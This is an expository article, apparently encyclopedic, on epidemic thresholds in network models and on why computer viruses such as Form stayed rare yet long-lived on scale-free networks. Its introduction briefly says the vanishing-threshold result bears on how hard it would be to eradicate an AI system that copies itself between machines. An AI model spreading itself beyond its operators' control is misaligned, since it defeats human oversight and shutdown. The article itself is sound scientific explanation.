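# Vanishing epidemic thresholds on scale-free networks and the persistence of computer viruses

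## How infections on networks are modelled

The epidemic threshold is the rate of spread below which an infection dies out quickly and above which it can last. The idea comes from work on human disease, but the same equations describe anything that copies itself from host to host, including computer viruses. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that the threshold can vanish in a standard model if a few members of a network have very many connections. They thought this could help to explain epidemics of computer viruses. The result is also relevant to how hard it would be to eradicate other self-copying software, including any AI system able to copy itself from machine to machine.

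### Networks and contacts

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Here a node is a machine, a person or a software agent, and a link is a connection along which infection can pass. A node's degree, usually written k, is the number of links it has. A hub is a node whose degree is far above average.

The contact network of an infection is the network of links that the infection can use to spread. Barabási (2014), in *Spreading Phenomena*, gives the example of smartphone viruses. A virus that used Bluetooth could infect phones within about 10 to 30 metres, so it spread among people who were near one another, roughly as influenza does. A virus that used multimedia messages went to the numbers in the phone's address book, however far away their owners were. The same phones therefore formed a quite different network for each virus. A contact network may also look nothing like the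 underlying network of cables and radio signals.

Some links work in only one direction. For example, Ann may have Bob's number while Bob does not have Ann's. The basic models leave this out, so infection can cross every link in both directions.

### Cleaned, or cleaned and patched

Two models do most of the work in this field. They differ in what happens to a node after it recovers.

In the SIS model (susceptible-infected-susceptible), a node that recovers can be infected again immediately. In the SIR model (susceptible-infected-removed), a node can be infected only once, and afterwards it counts as removed whether it is immune, dead or offline.

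Mirai, malware that took over home routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016, illustrates both the SIS and SIR models. According to *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Mirai continuously scanned the internet for these devices and tried 62 common default usernames and passwords on them. It was stored only in a device's working memory, so a reboot removed it. But an owner who rebooted a camera and put it back online with the factory password could expect it to be reinfected quickly. This follows the SIS model, because the camera was cleaned but still vulnerable. If the owner also set a strong password, Mirai could no longer infect the camera, which corresponds to removal in the SIR model. A real outbreak involves owners of both kinds, so neither model fits it perfectly.

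In both models, infection passes along a link from an infected node to a susceptible one at a rate β, and an infected node recovers at a rate μ, regardless of its neighbours' states. Because the recovery rate is constant, some nodes recover almost at once and others only after a long time, with an average of 1/μ. Modellers assume a constant rate more for convenience than because of evidence. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in their review *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, warn that other patterns of infection and recovery times can produce more complicated behaviour.

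The spreading rate, λ, is the infection rate, β, divided by the recovery rate, μ. If a machine stays infected for ten days on average and, while infected, passes the infection along any given link about once in a hundred days, then λ is 0.1. Only this ratio matters for whether the infection survives, so cleaning machines twice as fast has the same effect on its survival as halving the infection rate.

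### The threshold when all nodes are alike

In a network where every node has about k links, an infected node stays infected for an average time of 1/μ and can infect each neighbour at rate β during that time. While the infection is still rare, nearly all of those neighbours are healthy, so the node causes about βk/μ = λk new infections. This number is R₀, the basic reproduction number. The infection grows if λk is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, so the threshold is λ = 1/k. At this early stage, the reasoning is the same for SIS and SIR.

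Growth cannot go on for ever, because infected nodes increasingly have infected neighbours. Let ρ be the prevalence, meaning the share of nodes infected at a given time, and measure time in units of the average infection. In the SIS model the prevalence then changes as

dρ/dt = −ρ + λkρ(1 − ρ).

The −ρ term represents recoveries. The other term represents new infections, and it includes the factor (1 − ρ) because only a healthy neighbour can be infected. Setting the change to zero gives the level at which recoveries and new infections balance, ρ = 1 − 1/(λk), provided that λk is above 1. Otherwise the only steady state is ρ = 0.

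With k = 6 the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167. At λ = 0.1 each infected node causes 0.6 new infections. Prevalence falls by about a third per average infection time, so an outbreak of a thousand machines shrinks to about one after 17 infection times. At λ = 0.3 each infected node causes 1.8 new infections at first, and the outbreak slightly more than doubles per infection time. It levels off at 1 − 1/1.8, or 44% of the network. At that level 56% of a node's neighbours are healthy, so each infected node causes about one new infection (1.8 × 0.56) and prevalence stays steady.

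This calculation uses mean-field theory, which replaces a node's actual neighbours with an average over the whole network. But an infected node caught the infection from one of its neighbours and has probably passed it to others, so more of its neighbours are infected than the average suggests, and some of its attempts to infect them are wasted. The theory is still good enough for networks whose nodes all have close to the average number of neighbours. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran the SIS model on such networks, with an average degree of 6 and between a thousand and three million nodes. They found a threshold of 0.164 ± 0.01, against the predicted 0.167. Below the threshold the infection died away exponentially, and just as fast in a network of three million nodes as in one of 300,000.

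### Degree distributions and hubs

The assumption that all nodes have about the same degree fails on scale-free networks. A network's degree distribution is the share of nodes that have each degree. If links are placed between nodes at random, this distribution is Poisson and roughly bell-shaped, so most nodes have a degree close to the average and hardly any are far from it.

Human height has a bell-shaped distribution. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. City populations approximately follow a power law, as do the degrees of nodes (the number of links each has) in many networks. In a power law, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−γ), where the exponent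 γ is a constant. If γ = 3, nodes with twice the degree are eight times rarer, whether the increase is from 10 links to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Such networks are called scale-free because no degree is typical. Their exponent usually lies between 2 and 3.

Barabási's textbook *Network Science* compares a road map with an airline map. No city has hundreds of motorways, but a few airports have flights to almost everywhere, while most have very few. The textbook's main example is a 1998 map of about 326,000 web pages, in which the average page had 4.6 incoming links and one page had 10,721.

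The table shows how many nodes in a million exceed a given degree in networks with an average degree of 6. The power-law figures come from Newman's formula for the share of nodes above degree k, which is (smallest degree/k)^(γ−1). The smallest degree is 3 when γ is 3, and 2 when γ is 2.5.

| Degree above | Bell-shaped (Poisson) | Power law, γ = 3 | Power law, γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42,600 | 90,000 | 89,400 |
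| 100 | 0 | 900 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9 | 89 |

The networks are not very different up to degree 10, and it is mainly their hubs that distinguish them. The hubs also raise the average degree, even though about half the nodes in the network with γ = 3 have a degree of 4 or less.

The mean squared degree, which is the average of the squares of all the nodes' degrees, matters most for epidemics. In the Poisson network it is 42, however large the network. In a scale-free network with γ of 3 or less, it grows without limit as the network grows. When γ = 3, for example, the nodes can be sorted into tenfold bands, from 10 to 100 links, from 100 to 1,000, and so on. Each band holds a hundred times fewer nodes than the one below it, but the squares of their degrees are a hundred times larger, so every band adds the same amount to the mean square, about 41. A larger network has larger hubs, and therefore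 more bands. With a million nodes, the largest hub has around 3,000 links and the mean square is about 124. With a billion nodes, these rise to around 95,000 links and about 187.

This growth is slow, but it is much faster when γ is below 3, because each band then adds more than the one below it. With γ = 2.5, the same formulas give a mean square of about 1,200 for a million nodes and 12,000 for a billion. When γ is above 3, each band adds less than the one below it, and the total levels off. The average degree stays near 6 in all these examples, because degree rises only tenfold from one band to the next, which is too little to make up for the growing rarity of the nodes.

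Real networks are finite, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that physical and other constraints limit the degree of their hubs. The mean square degree of a real network is therefore finite too, but it can still be much larger than the average degree would suggest. A hub is both more exposed to infection and better placed to pass it on, which is roughly why the threshold depends on the square of the degree and why, as the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) records, it vanishes for exponents of 3 or less.

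In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert proposed a simple growth rule that produces such hubs. Nodes join the network one at a time, each with a fixed number of links, and each link attaches to an existing node with a probability proportional to that node's degree. Early nodes gain a lead in links and keep extending it, and this "rich-gets-richer" process produces a power law with γ = 3. The hubs disappear if new links don't favour well-connected nodes, and if links are added to a fixed set of nodes instead of a growing one, every node eventually links to every other.

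With three links per new node, this rule produces almost exactly the network in the γ = 3 column of the table, and it is the one that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used for their main simulations. (Their paper writes the exponent as 2 + γ, so a γ of 1 there is a γ of 3 here.)

### Taking off, being common, and lasting

An infection can grow from a few cases, become common, and persist. These three outcomes are different but easy to confuse.

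Even above the threshold, whether an infection causes a large outbreak depends partly on chance. In the earlier network with k = 6 and λ = 0.3, which is well above the threshold, a single infected machine has a 36% chance of being cleaned before it infects another. Even if it does infect another, both may be cleaned soon afterwards. Under the mean-field assumptions, the overall chance that an infection starting from one machine dies out early is 1/(λk), or 56%. With ten infected machines at the start, it is about 0.3%.

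An infection that takes off may become common and then disappear. Under SIR rules, in a well-mixed population with the same λk of 1.8, prevalence peaks at about 12%, and the infection has passed through about 73% of the population by the time it dies out. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) likewise distinguishes the models by their outcomes above the threshold, where SIS settles at a lasting share of infected nodes, while SIR ends with no infected nodes and a substantial share that were previously infected.

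An infection can also persist at low prevalence. Under SIS rules with k = 6 and λ = 0.17, just over the threshold, it persists with only 2% of machines infected at any moment. Low prevalence therefore doesn't mean that an infection is about to go extinct.

Persistence here means that an infection survives somewhere in the network for a long time, though not for ever, because chance recoveries will eventually clear the last infected node on any finite network. Mata (2020), in *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states*, notes that the healthy state is the only truly permanent one in a finite system, even above the threshold. How soon the infection dies out depends a good deal on how many machines are infected, and *Opinion Dynamics* describes persistence as increasingly fragile as R₀ falls towards 1. In an office network of 500 machines, a prevalence of 2% is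 ten machines, and a few days of lucky cleaning could eliminate the infection. In a network of a million, the same prevalence is 20,000 machines, which chance alone will not clear for a very long time.

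## The puzzle of rare but long-lived computer viruses

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM used the mathematics of epidemics to work out when a computer virus would spread. Viruses then travelled mostly on floppy disks that people carried between PCs. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, describes Kephart and White's model. PCs are the nodes of a random directed network, and a link from one PC to another means that the first can infect the second. A virus crosses each link at a constant "birth rate", and users find and clean infected PCs at a constant "death rate". A cleaned PC can catch the virus again, so this is an SIS model.

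The model assumes all PCs have about the same number of links, so it gives the same equation and threshold as the mean-field calculation above. A virus can last only if R₀ is above 1. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, show both outcomes in simulations of 100 machines. A virus that spread five times as fast as users removed it climbed quickly, then levelled off (the formula puts the plateau at 80 machines). One that spread 10% more slowly than users removed it reached only a few machines before dying out. The IBM team also found that growth could be much slower than exponential, even roughly linear, if people shared software mainly with those around them.

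### Virus incidents in large companies

IBM monitored several hundred thousand PCs in large organisations, with a bias towards the United States. Staff recorded each incident, which began when a virus got in from outside and included every PC it infected before they removed it. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, report that the average incident involved 3.4 PCs when the organisations were first introducing antivirus measures, and 1.6 in 1991. Because large outbreaks were rare, they concluded that these organisations were below the epidemic threshold and that nearly every incident came from outside. The number of incidents involving each virus therefore roughly indicated how common it was in the rest of the world.

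Most viruses hardly spread. In the early 1990s the team had seen only 15% to 20% of the viruses in its collection in real incidents, and most of those only once or twice. By 1995 thousands of viruses were known, and the share had fallen below 10%.

The successful ones spread slowly and then levelled off, as the model predicted. The Jerusalem virus, which appeared in December 1987, became more common until the end of 1990 and stayed at about the same level through 1991. It then declined, which White and colleagues attributed to the virus often stopping Windows from starting, so that users had to remove it. The Form virus first appeared in an incident in 1990 and took more than a year to start rising noticeably. It became the most common virus in the world during 1992 and 1993, and levelled off by the end of 1994. It was still around five years later, when Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence*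 (1999), a monthly table for December of that year, listed 11 confirmed reports.

The model did not predict how low these plateaus would be. Well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs, counting all viruses together, and that rate had barely changed for years. An incident rate isn't the same as prevalence, and nobody had counted the infected machines worldwide. But in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the IBM work and other studies to estimate the typical prevalence of an established virus at about one computer in 1,000, or less.

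In 1995 the IBM team still thought its models explained the main features of virus spread. But in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, White (1998) listed the low prevalence of viruses as an unsolved mystery.

### How long viruses lasted

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani added evidence about lifetimes. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), they analysed the reports that Virus Bulletin, a British magazine about computer viruses, had published from February 1996 to March 2000. These covered 814 viruses, which they sorted into three classes by what the virus infects:

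- File viruses infect programs, and spread when someone runs an infected program.
- Boot viruses copy themselves into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up, so restarting the machine does not remove them.
- Macro viruses infect documents such as spreadsheets and word-processor files, and can therefore spread between different kinds of computer.

For each class, they calculated a survival probability, the share of viruses still circulating a given time after first appearing. They included only viruses that appeared and disappeared within the 50 months of data.

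The survival probability fell sharply in the first two months, since most new viruses never caused a significant outbreak. After that it decayed exponentially as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the characteristic lifetime, so a virus was equally likely to disappear in any given month, however old it was. For boot and macro viruses τ was about 14 months, and for file viruses it was 6 to 9 months. With a τ of 14 months, the chance of disappearing is about 7% a month, so about 42% of the viruses that get through the early drop are still circulating a year later, and 8% after three years. The average lifetime of all new viruses was shorter than τ because most disappeared during the early drop.

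Antivirus companies usually had a remedy on the market within days or weeks of the first report. Vespignani's *Cyber-Virus*, a short account for general readers, put the delay at no more than two or three weeks, which would make the lifetime of a typical boot or macro virus 20 to 30 times as long as the delay. The remedies worked, but many people did not use them. White and colleagues noted in 1995 that even old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses. Vespignani's *The Role of Connectivity Patterns in Computer Virus Spreading* reports that the ILoveYou email worm of May 2000 also persisted and was still on the list of viruses in circulation two years later.

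The lifetimes measure how long whole virus strains kept circulating. A strain can circulate for years even if each infected PC stays infected for only a week, just as influenza persists although patients recover. The data therefore don't show how long individual machines stayed infected, or what share of machines had a virus at any time.

The figures also depend on who sends in reports. Virus Bulletin compiled its table from confirmed reports that it received directly or through other companies. The December 1999 table has 878 reports of 35 viruses, nine of which were reported only once. Without that one report, any of the nine would have seemed absent that month, though it might still have been on thousands of machines. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. In early March 1992, news stories warned that the Michelangelo virus was about to destroy data on huge numbers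 of PCs. So many people checked their machines that reports of all viruses rose sharply, although White and colleagues found no sign that viruses were spreading any faster.

The ColdApe virus sent an email from infected computers to Nick FitzGerald of Virus Bulletin every day, and the magazine counted each message as a new incident. According to *The Number of the Beasts* (Zenkin, 2000), ColdApe made up 8,622 of the 33,830 incidents in 1999. Inflated counts matter little for a study of lifetimes, because a single report is enough to show that a virus is still circulating. But Virus Bulletin then left ColdApe out of its February 2000 table, and an omission like that matters more because it can make a surviving virus look extinct.

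The 50-month window is a bigger source of error, and it makes viruses look shorter-lived than they were. The sample excludes Form, because it appeared before 1996, and any virus still circulating when the data ended. If new viruses appear at a steady rate, one that lasts 10 months has a four in five chance of fitting inside the window, compared with one in five for a virus that lasts 40 months. The true lifetimes were therefore probably longer than 14 months and 6 to 9 months, which makes the survival of these viruses more striking.

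### Why the threshold model needs fine-tuning

In a model with a threshold, a virus cannot easily be both rare and long-lived. Below the threshold, the infection dies away with a characteristic lifetime of 1/(1 − R₀), measured in average infection times. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived this formula and confirmed it in the simulations described earlier. Above the threshold, the virus settles at a prevalence of 1 − 1/R₀. The table gives results for several values of R₀.

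| R₀ | Characteristic lifetime, in average infection times | Share of machines infected at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | none |
| 0.99 | 100 | none |
| 1.001 | very long | 0.1% |
| 1.01 | very long | 1% |
| 1.1 | very long | 9% |
| 1.5 | very long | 33% |
| 2 | very long | 50% |
| 5 | very long | 80% |

A virus whose prevalence has settled at one machine in 1,000 must have an R₀ of about 1.001. Even if the prevalence were ten times higher, R₀ would have to be within about 1% of the threshold. The same would have to be true of every established virus, since none became very common.

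The viruses are very unlikely to all be so close to the threshold by chance. R₀ depends on how a virus infects machines, how often people exchange disks or files, and how soon they notice that something is wrong, and these varied a great deal. Form could infect disks in any drive, while Stoned, another boot virus, could infect only those in the A: drive. Stoned sometimes displayed a message that revealed its presence, whereas the only symptom of Form was a slight clicking of the keys on the 18th of each month. Different people wrote these viruses, and none of them could have calculated R₀ in advance, let alone adjusted it to within a tenth of a percent.

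Even if a virus started with an R₀ of 1.001, that value would soon change. If people exchanged disks 10% more often, the virus's prevalence would eventually rise from 0.1% to about 9%, and if they exchanged them 10% less often, it would die out. White thought the required coincidence "too remarkable to believe" and concluded that something was wrong with the model.

Natural selection among viruses explains why the survivors are above the threshold, since the others have died out, but not why they are all only just above it. Some should have an R₀ of 1.5 or 2, and these would infect a third or a half of all machines, respectively.

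Fine-tuning would also make viruses spread far too slowly. With an R₀ of 1.001 and an average infection lasting two weeks, the number of infected machines would take about 27 years to double. Form became the world's most common virus less than four years after its first recorded incident. The basic model can therefore match either the low plateau or the speed of the rise, but not both.

The argument from how few viruses took off is weaker. White pointed out that 1 − 1/R₀ is also the chance that a virus takes off from a single infected machine. Since few viruses ever took off, R₀ again seemed to be barely above 1 for nearly all of them. But a virus with an R₀ of 0.3 also fails to take off, so the high failure rate doesn't require R₀ to be tuned close to 1. Kephart and White had themselves suggested in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) that many viruses were simply below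 the threshold.

The second weak point is Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's argument that lifetimes of many months, much longer than a virus takes to spread or a user takes to remove it, imply a spreading rate above the threshold. The argument depends on how long machines stayed infected, which the Virus Bulletin data don't include. If the average was two weeks, a virus below the threshold would need an R₀ of about 0.97 to have a characteristic lifetime of 14 months. If many owners never checked their PCs and the average was three months, an R₀ of about 0.8 would be enough, which would be no great coincidence. The exponential shape of the survival curve doesn't help settle the matter either, because infections below the threshold also die out exponentially.

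Some of the obscure viruses in the data could therefore have been dying out slowly, but this can't be true of the common ones. A virus with an R₀ of 0.97 that starts on one machine infects only about 33 machines on average before it disappears, whereas Zenkin counted 1,517 reported incidents of Form alone between 1995 and May 2000. The strongest evidence against the model is thus that viruses like Form spread around the world but remained rare.

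White wanted a model in which a fairly large change in how infectious a virus is would make only a small difference to its prevalence. He suspected that patterns of contact were uneven, perhaps with some groups of heavily infected machines, or that computing changed too fast for viruses to reach their plateau. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that there was no epidemic threshold because viruses spread on scale-free networks.

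## The derivation of the vanishing threshold

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani kept the SIS model and changed only the network. When all nodes are alike, a single number, the prevalence ρ, describes the infection. On a scale-free network, a machine with 3 links and one with 3,000 have very different chances of being infected, so the two researchers tracked the prevalence separately for nodes of each degree.

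*Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model with Mitigation on Scale-Free Networks* (Delboni and Hase, 2026) traces the equations to the "proportional mixing" models that epidemiologists developed in the 1980s, partly to study gonorrhoea. Epidemiologists also knew that the threshold falls as contacts become more unequal, as Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani acknowledge in *Immunization of complex networks*. The new step in 2001 was to apply the equations to power-law networks, where the inequality has no upper limit.

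### An equation for each degree

Let P(k) be the share of nodes that have degree k, and let ρₖ be the share of those nodes that are infected. With time again measured in average infections, ρₖ changes as

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ.

As before, the first term represents recoveries and the second represents new infections. The new quantity, Θ (theta), is the chance that the node at the other end of a link is infected. In the earlier model, where all nodes were alike, Θ was the prevalence. Here it is unknown, but the theory assumes it is the same for every link.

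Setting the change to zero gives the steady state:

ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

For nodes with few links, the denominator of this fraction is close to 1, so a node with twice the degree is about twice as likely to be infected. For large hubs, the fraction levels off just below 1, because such hubs are already infected nearly all the time and extra links can add little.

### Where a random link leads

To find Θ, we need to know what kind of node a link leads to. An imaginary network of 1,000 nodes has 990 ordinary nodes with 3 links each and 10 hubs with 103 links each, so the average degree is 4. Every link has two ends, and of the 4,000 ends, 2,970 belong to ordinary nodes and 1,030 to hubs. The hubs are only 1% of the nodes, but a randomly followed link leads to a hub about 26% of the time.

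In general, nodes of degree k have k link ends each, so the chance of arriving at one is proportional to k times P(k). Dividing by the average degree, ⟨k⟩, makes these chances add up to 1. Θ is therefore the average of ρₖ over all degrees, with each degree weighted by kP(k)/⟨k⟩. Putting in the steady-state formula for ρₖ gives an equation with only one unknown:

Θ = Σ [kP(k)/⟨k⟩] × λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ),

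where Σ means the sum over all degrees. Θ appears on both sides because a node's neighbours catch the infection from their own neighbours, who are exposed to the same average risk.

At λ = 0.1 the solution for the imaginary network is Θ = 0.23. The hubs are infected 70% of the time and the ordinary nodes 6%, so the overall prevalence is 7%. If all 1,000 nodes had 4 links instead, R₀ would be 0.4 and the infection would quickly disappear.

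### Mean degree over mean squared degree

The equation for Θ always has the solution Θ = 0, in which no node is infected. The infection can last only if the equation has a second solution between 0 and 1.

Imagine plotting both sides against Θ. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side also starts at zero. While Θ is tiny, λkΘ is negligible next to 1, so the right side is roughly Θ times λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. After that it bends downwards, since the hubs level off, and it is still below 1 when Θ reaches 1. A curve of this shape crosses the straight line only if it starts out steeper than the line, which means that λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ must be greater than 1. The threshold is therefore

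λ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

the mean degree divided by the mean squared degree.

The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree of the node at the end of a random link, so the threshold is now one over the average degree of a neighbour rather than of a node. In the imaginary network, a typical node has 3 links but its neighbours have 29 on average, and the threshold is 0.035 rather than 0.25. If all nodes have the same degree, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² and the formula gives the old threshold of 1/⟨k⟩.

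When γ is 3 or less, the mean squared degree of a scale-free network increases without limit as the network grows, so the threshold goes to zero. For γ = 3 and an average degree of 6, the threshold calculated from the mean squares given earlier is about 0.048 for a million nodes and 0.032 for a billion. For γ = 2.5, it is 0.005 for a million nodes.

### How common the infection becomes

When the threshold is zero, infection can persist at any spreading rate, but its level may be low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated this level explicitly for the Barabási–Albert network, in which each new node adds m links.

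They treated the degree as a continuous quantity, with P(k) = 2m²/k³ for degrees of m and above, which gives an average degree of 2m. The sum in the equation for Θ then becomes an integral, and after dividing both sides by Θ what remains is

1 = mλ ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ)).

This equation shows directly why there is no threshold. The logarithm grows without limit as Θ shrinks, so however small λ is, some value of Θ makes the right side equal to 1. That value is

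Θ = 1/[mλ(e^(1/(mλ)) − 1)].

Averaging ρₖ over all nodes, this time without the extra weight for links, gives a prevalence of ρ = 2mλΘ(1 − Θ). For small λ this is approximately

ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(mλ)).

The table applies the approximate formula to m = 3, where the average degree is 6. The last column shows the number of links, k, at which a node is infected half the time. This happens when λkΘ = 1, so k = 1/(λΘ).

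| λ | Prevalence | Infected nodes in 8.5 million | Links needed to be infected half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 600,000 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 22,000 | 2,350 |
| 0.02 | 0.000012% | 1 | 52 million |

All three rates are well below 0.167, the threshold when every node has six links, so none of these infections could last on such a network.

At λ = 0.02, however, the predicted prevalence is only one node in 8.7 million. An infection can't persist at that level in a network of 8.5 million nodes, because it would end the first time its only host recovered before passing it on. The prediction also relies on hubs with tens of millions of links, far more than the network has nodes. A Barabási–Albert network would need about 300 trillion nodes before it was likely to contain such a hub. For a network of 8.5 million nodes, the finite-size formula from the same theory, given in Pastor-Satorras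 and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, puts the threshold at about 0.042. The claim that a virus persists at any spreading rate therefore applies only to an infinitely large network.

The exponentially small prevalence is also peculiar to γ = 3. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani solved the equations for other exponents too, with these results:

| Exponent γ | Threshold | Prevalence just above the threshold is proportional to |
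|---|---|---|
| between 2 and 3 | 0 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) |
| 3 | 0 | e^(−1/(mλ)) |
| between 3 and 4 | (γ − 3)/[m(γ − 2)] | (λ − threshold)^(1/(γ−3)) |
| above 4 | (γ − 3)/[m(γ − 2)] | λ − threshold |

Here m is the smallest degree in the network. When the degree exponent is above 4, the infection behaves much as it does when all nodes are alike. When the exponent is between 3 and 4, there is still a threshold, but prevalence rises very gradually at first above it.

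The infection is much more common when γ is below 3 than when it equals 3. With γ = 2.5 and the same average degree of 6, the equations give a prevalence of about 14% at λ = 0.1, 5% at λ = 0.05 and 1% at λ = 0.02. At λ = 0.02, lowering γ from 3 to 2.5 makes the infection nearly 100,000 times as common.

### The simulations

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked the theory by simulating the SIS model on Barabási–Albert networks with m = 3 and between 1,000 and 8.5 million nodes. They infected half the nodes at the start, waited for the infection's prevalence to settle, then measured it. They averaged each result over at least 100 starting configurations, on at least 10 different networks, and included only runs in which the infection was still alive. The averages therefore show how common a surviving infection is, not how likely an infection is to survive.

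Prevalence fell smoothly towards zero as λ fell, with no sign of a threshold. It followed the form e^(−C/λ), where C is a constant, and was the same for networks of different sizes. A small network can make a real threshold look like a smooth decline, but in that case prevalence near the threshold would have changed with the size of the network. The infected share of nodes of each degree, measured separately in networks of 500,000 nodes with λ between 0.065 and 0.1, also matched the formula for ρₖ.

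The formula predicts that 1/C equals m, which is 3, but Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani measured 2.5. They called this good agreement, and it is for the general shape of the curve. However, C is in an exponent, so a small error in it can change the prevalence a lot. If the factor of 2 in front of the exponential is right, the measured constant implies a prevalence of 0.07% at λ = 0.05, rather than the 0.25% given by the predicted constant.

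Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran a second set of simulations, each starting from a single infected node. The number of infected nodes grew as a power of time, more slowly than the exponential growth they had seen on networks whose nodes were nearly alike. They pointed out that nobody had found exponential growth in real computer viruses. At a spreading rate of λ = 0.065, the probability that an infection survived dropped sharply at first and then decayed exponentially, as it had in the Virus Bulletin data. Infections lasted longer on larger networks.

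Delboni and Hase ran newer simulations with γ = 2.25 and up to a million nodes. Small networks had a visible threshold, which moved towards zero as the networks grew, and the results approached the formula in the table. However, the simulations didn't include links between specific nodes. They assigned each node a number of contacts and calculated Θ from the whole population at every step. The simulations therefore confirm that the equations have been solved correctly, but they can't show whether the equations describe a network with fixed links.

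### What happens to the fine-tuning

In the old model, a virus can be rare but lasting only if its spreading rate is just above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that without a threshold, a wide range of low spreading rates would produce rare but lasting infections, and that this could explain such viruses without a finely tuned rate.

Prevalence is much less sensitive to λ than in the old model. On the Barabási–Albert network with m = 3, a prevalence of 0.1% requires a λ of about 0.044. If people then exchange disks 10% more often, prevalence doubles to 0.2%, whereas in the old model it rises to 9%. If they exchange them 10% less often, it falls to about 0.04%, whereas in the old model the virus dies out. To keep prevalence between 0.01% and 1%, λ can be anywhere from 0.034 to 0.063, nearly a factor of two, whereas in the old model λ can vary by only about 1%.

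Prevalence still depends more strongly on infectiousness than White wanted, since doubling λ from 0.044 makes the virus about 40 times as common. The power law for γ = 2.5 comes closer to this goal, because doubling λ only quadruples the prevalence. But λ then has to be very small for the virus to stay rare, with a prevalence of 0.1% requiring a λ of about 0.006.

The original paper is a little confusing on this point. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani describe the exponentially small prevalence as particularly relevant to the internet and the web, whose exponents they put at about 2.5, but their own formulas don't give an exponentially small prevalence at that exponent.

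The network's shape also does not hold back a virus that spreads well. At λ = 0.3, 45% of nodes are infected in the Barabási–Albert network, compared with 44% in the network where every node has six links. The theory therefore explains how a weak virus can survive and stay rare, but it explains the established viruses only if we assume they were all weak. That assumption is much more plausible than supposing they were all tuned to the same critical value, but neither the incident reports nor the lifetime data include a measurement of λ that could confirm it.

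### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, some of them easy to miss:

- A node that recovers can catch the infection again. The threshold also vanishes in the SIR model, where mean-field theory puts it at ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), but there it is the threshold for a large outbreak, not for a lasting infection.
- Infection passes along every link at the same rate, however many links a node has. A machine with 1,000 links therefore infects others 1,000 times as fast as a machine with one.
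- All nodes recover at the same rate. Nobody cleans the hubs sooner than other machines.
- Links join nodes without regard to their degrees, so a hub's neighbours are no more likely to be hubs than anyone else's.
- The states of neighbouring nodes are independent, as in the simpler mean-field calculation.
- The network is unlimited in size, and so are its hubs.

Later work has changed the independence assumption more than any other. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that the theory includes how many links each node has but not which nodes they lead to. In effect, it treats the links as if they were reshuffled much faster than the infection spreads, so a hub never catches the infection back from a neighbour it has just infected.

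The theory works well when contacts do change quickly. In *Metastability of the contact process on slowly evolving scale-free networks*, Jacob, Linker and Mörters (2024) studied networks in which nodes replace all their links from time to time. They proved that when well-connected nodes do this often enough, an infection can last at any spreading rate if γ is below 3, but dies out quickly at low rates if γ is above 3. In one standard type of network, prevalence for γ below 3 also followed the exponent in the table.

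The threshold is still zero on networks with fixed links, but the prevalence formula is often wrong. In *Metastable Densities for the Contact Process on Power Law Random Graphs* (2011), Mountford, Valesin and Yao proved that, for random networks, the exponent 1/(3 − γ) is correct only for γ up to 2.5. When γ is between 2.5 and 3, prevalence falls more slowly as λ decreases than the theory predicts.

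The difference is greatest at γ = 3. Can (2015), in *Metastability for the contact process on the preferential attachment graph*, proved that on networks grown by the Barabási–Albert rule, prevalence at low spreading rates is roughly proportional to λ³/|log λ|. Halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces that quantity about ninefold, but reduces the 2001 formula, 2e^(−1/(3λ)), by a factor of 17 million. At very low spreading rates, infection on a fixed network is still rare, but far more common than the 2001 formula implies.

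Fixed links also change which networks have a threshold. According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), the SIS threshold goes to zero on any random power-law network with fixed links, even if γ is above 3, as long as the largest hub keeps growing with the network.

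## Hubs as the source of persistence

The 2001 theory correctly predicts a threshold of zero for scale-free networks, but because it assumes that links are constantly reshuffled, it leaves out one reason for this result. On a network with fixed links, a neighbour that caught the infection from a hub can pass it back after the hub recovers. A large enough hub can keep an infection going this way for a very long time, even if the rest of the network could not sustain it.

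### A threshold for one particular network

A theory that allows for this has to include which nodes link to which. An adjacency matrix records this. It is a table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 where they don't. If ρᵢ is the probability that node i is infected, and aᵢⱼ is the matrix entry for nodes i and j, then

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ(1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ.

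The sum adds up the infection probabilities of the node's actual neighbours, and takes the place of kΘ in the 2001 equations.

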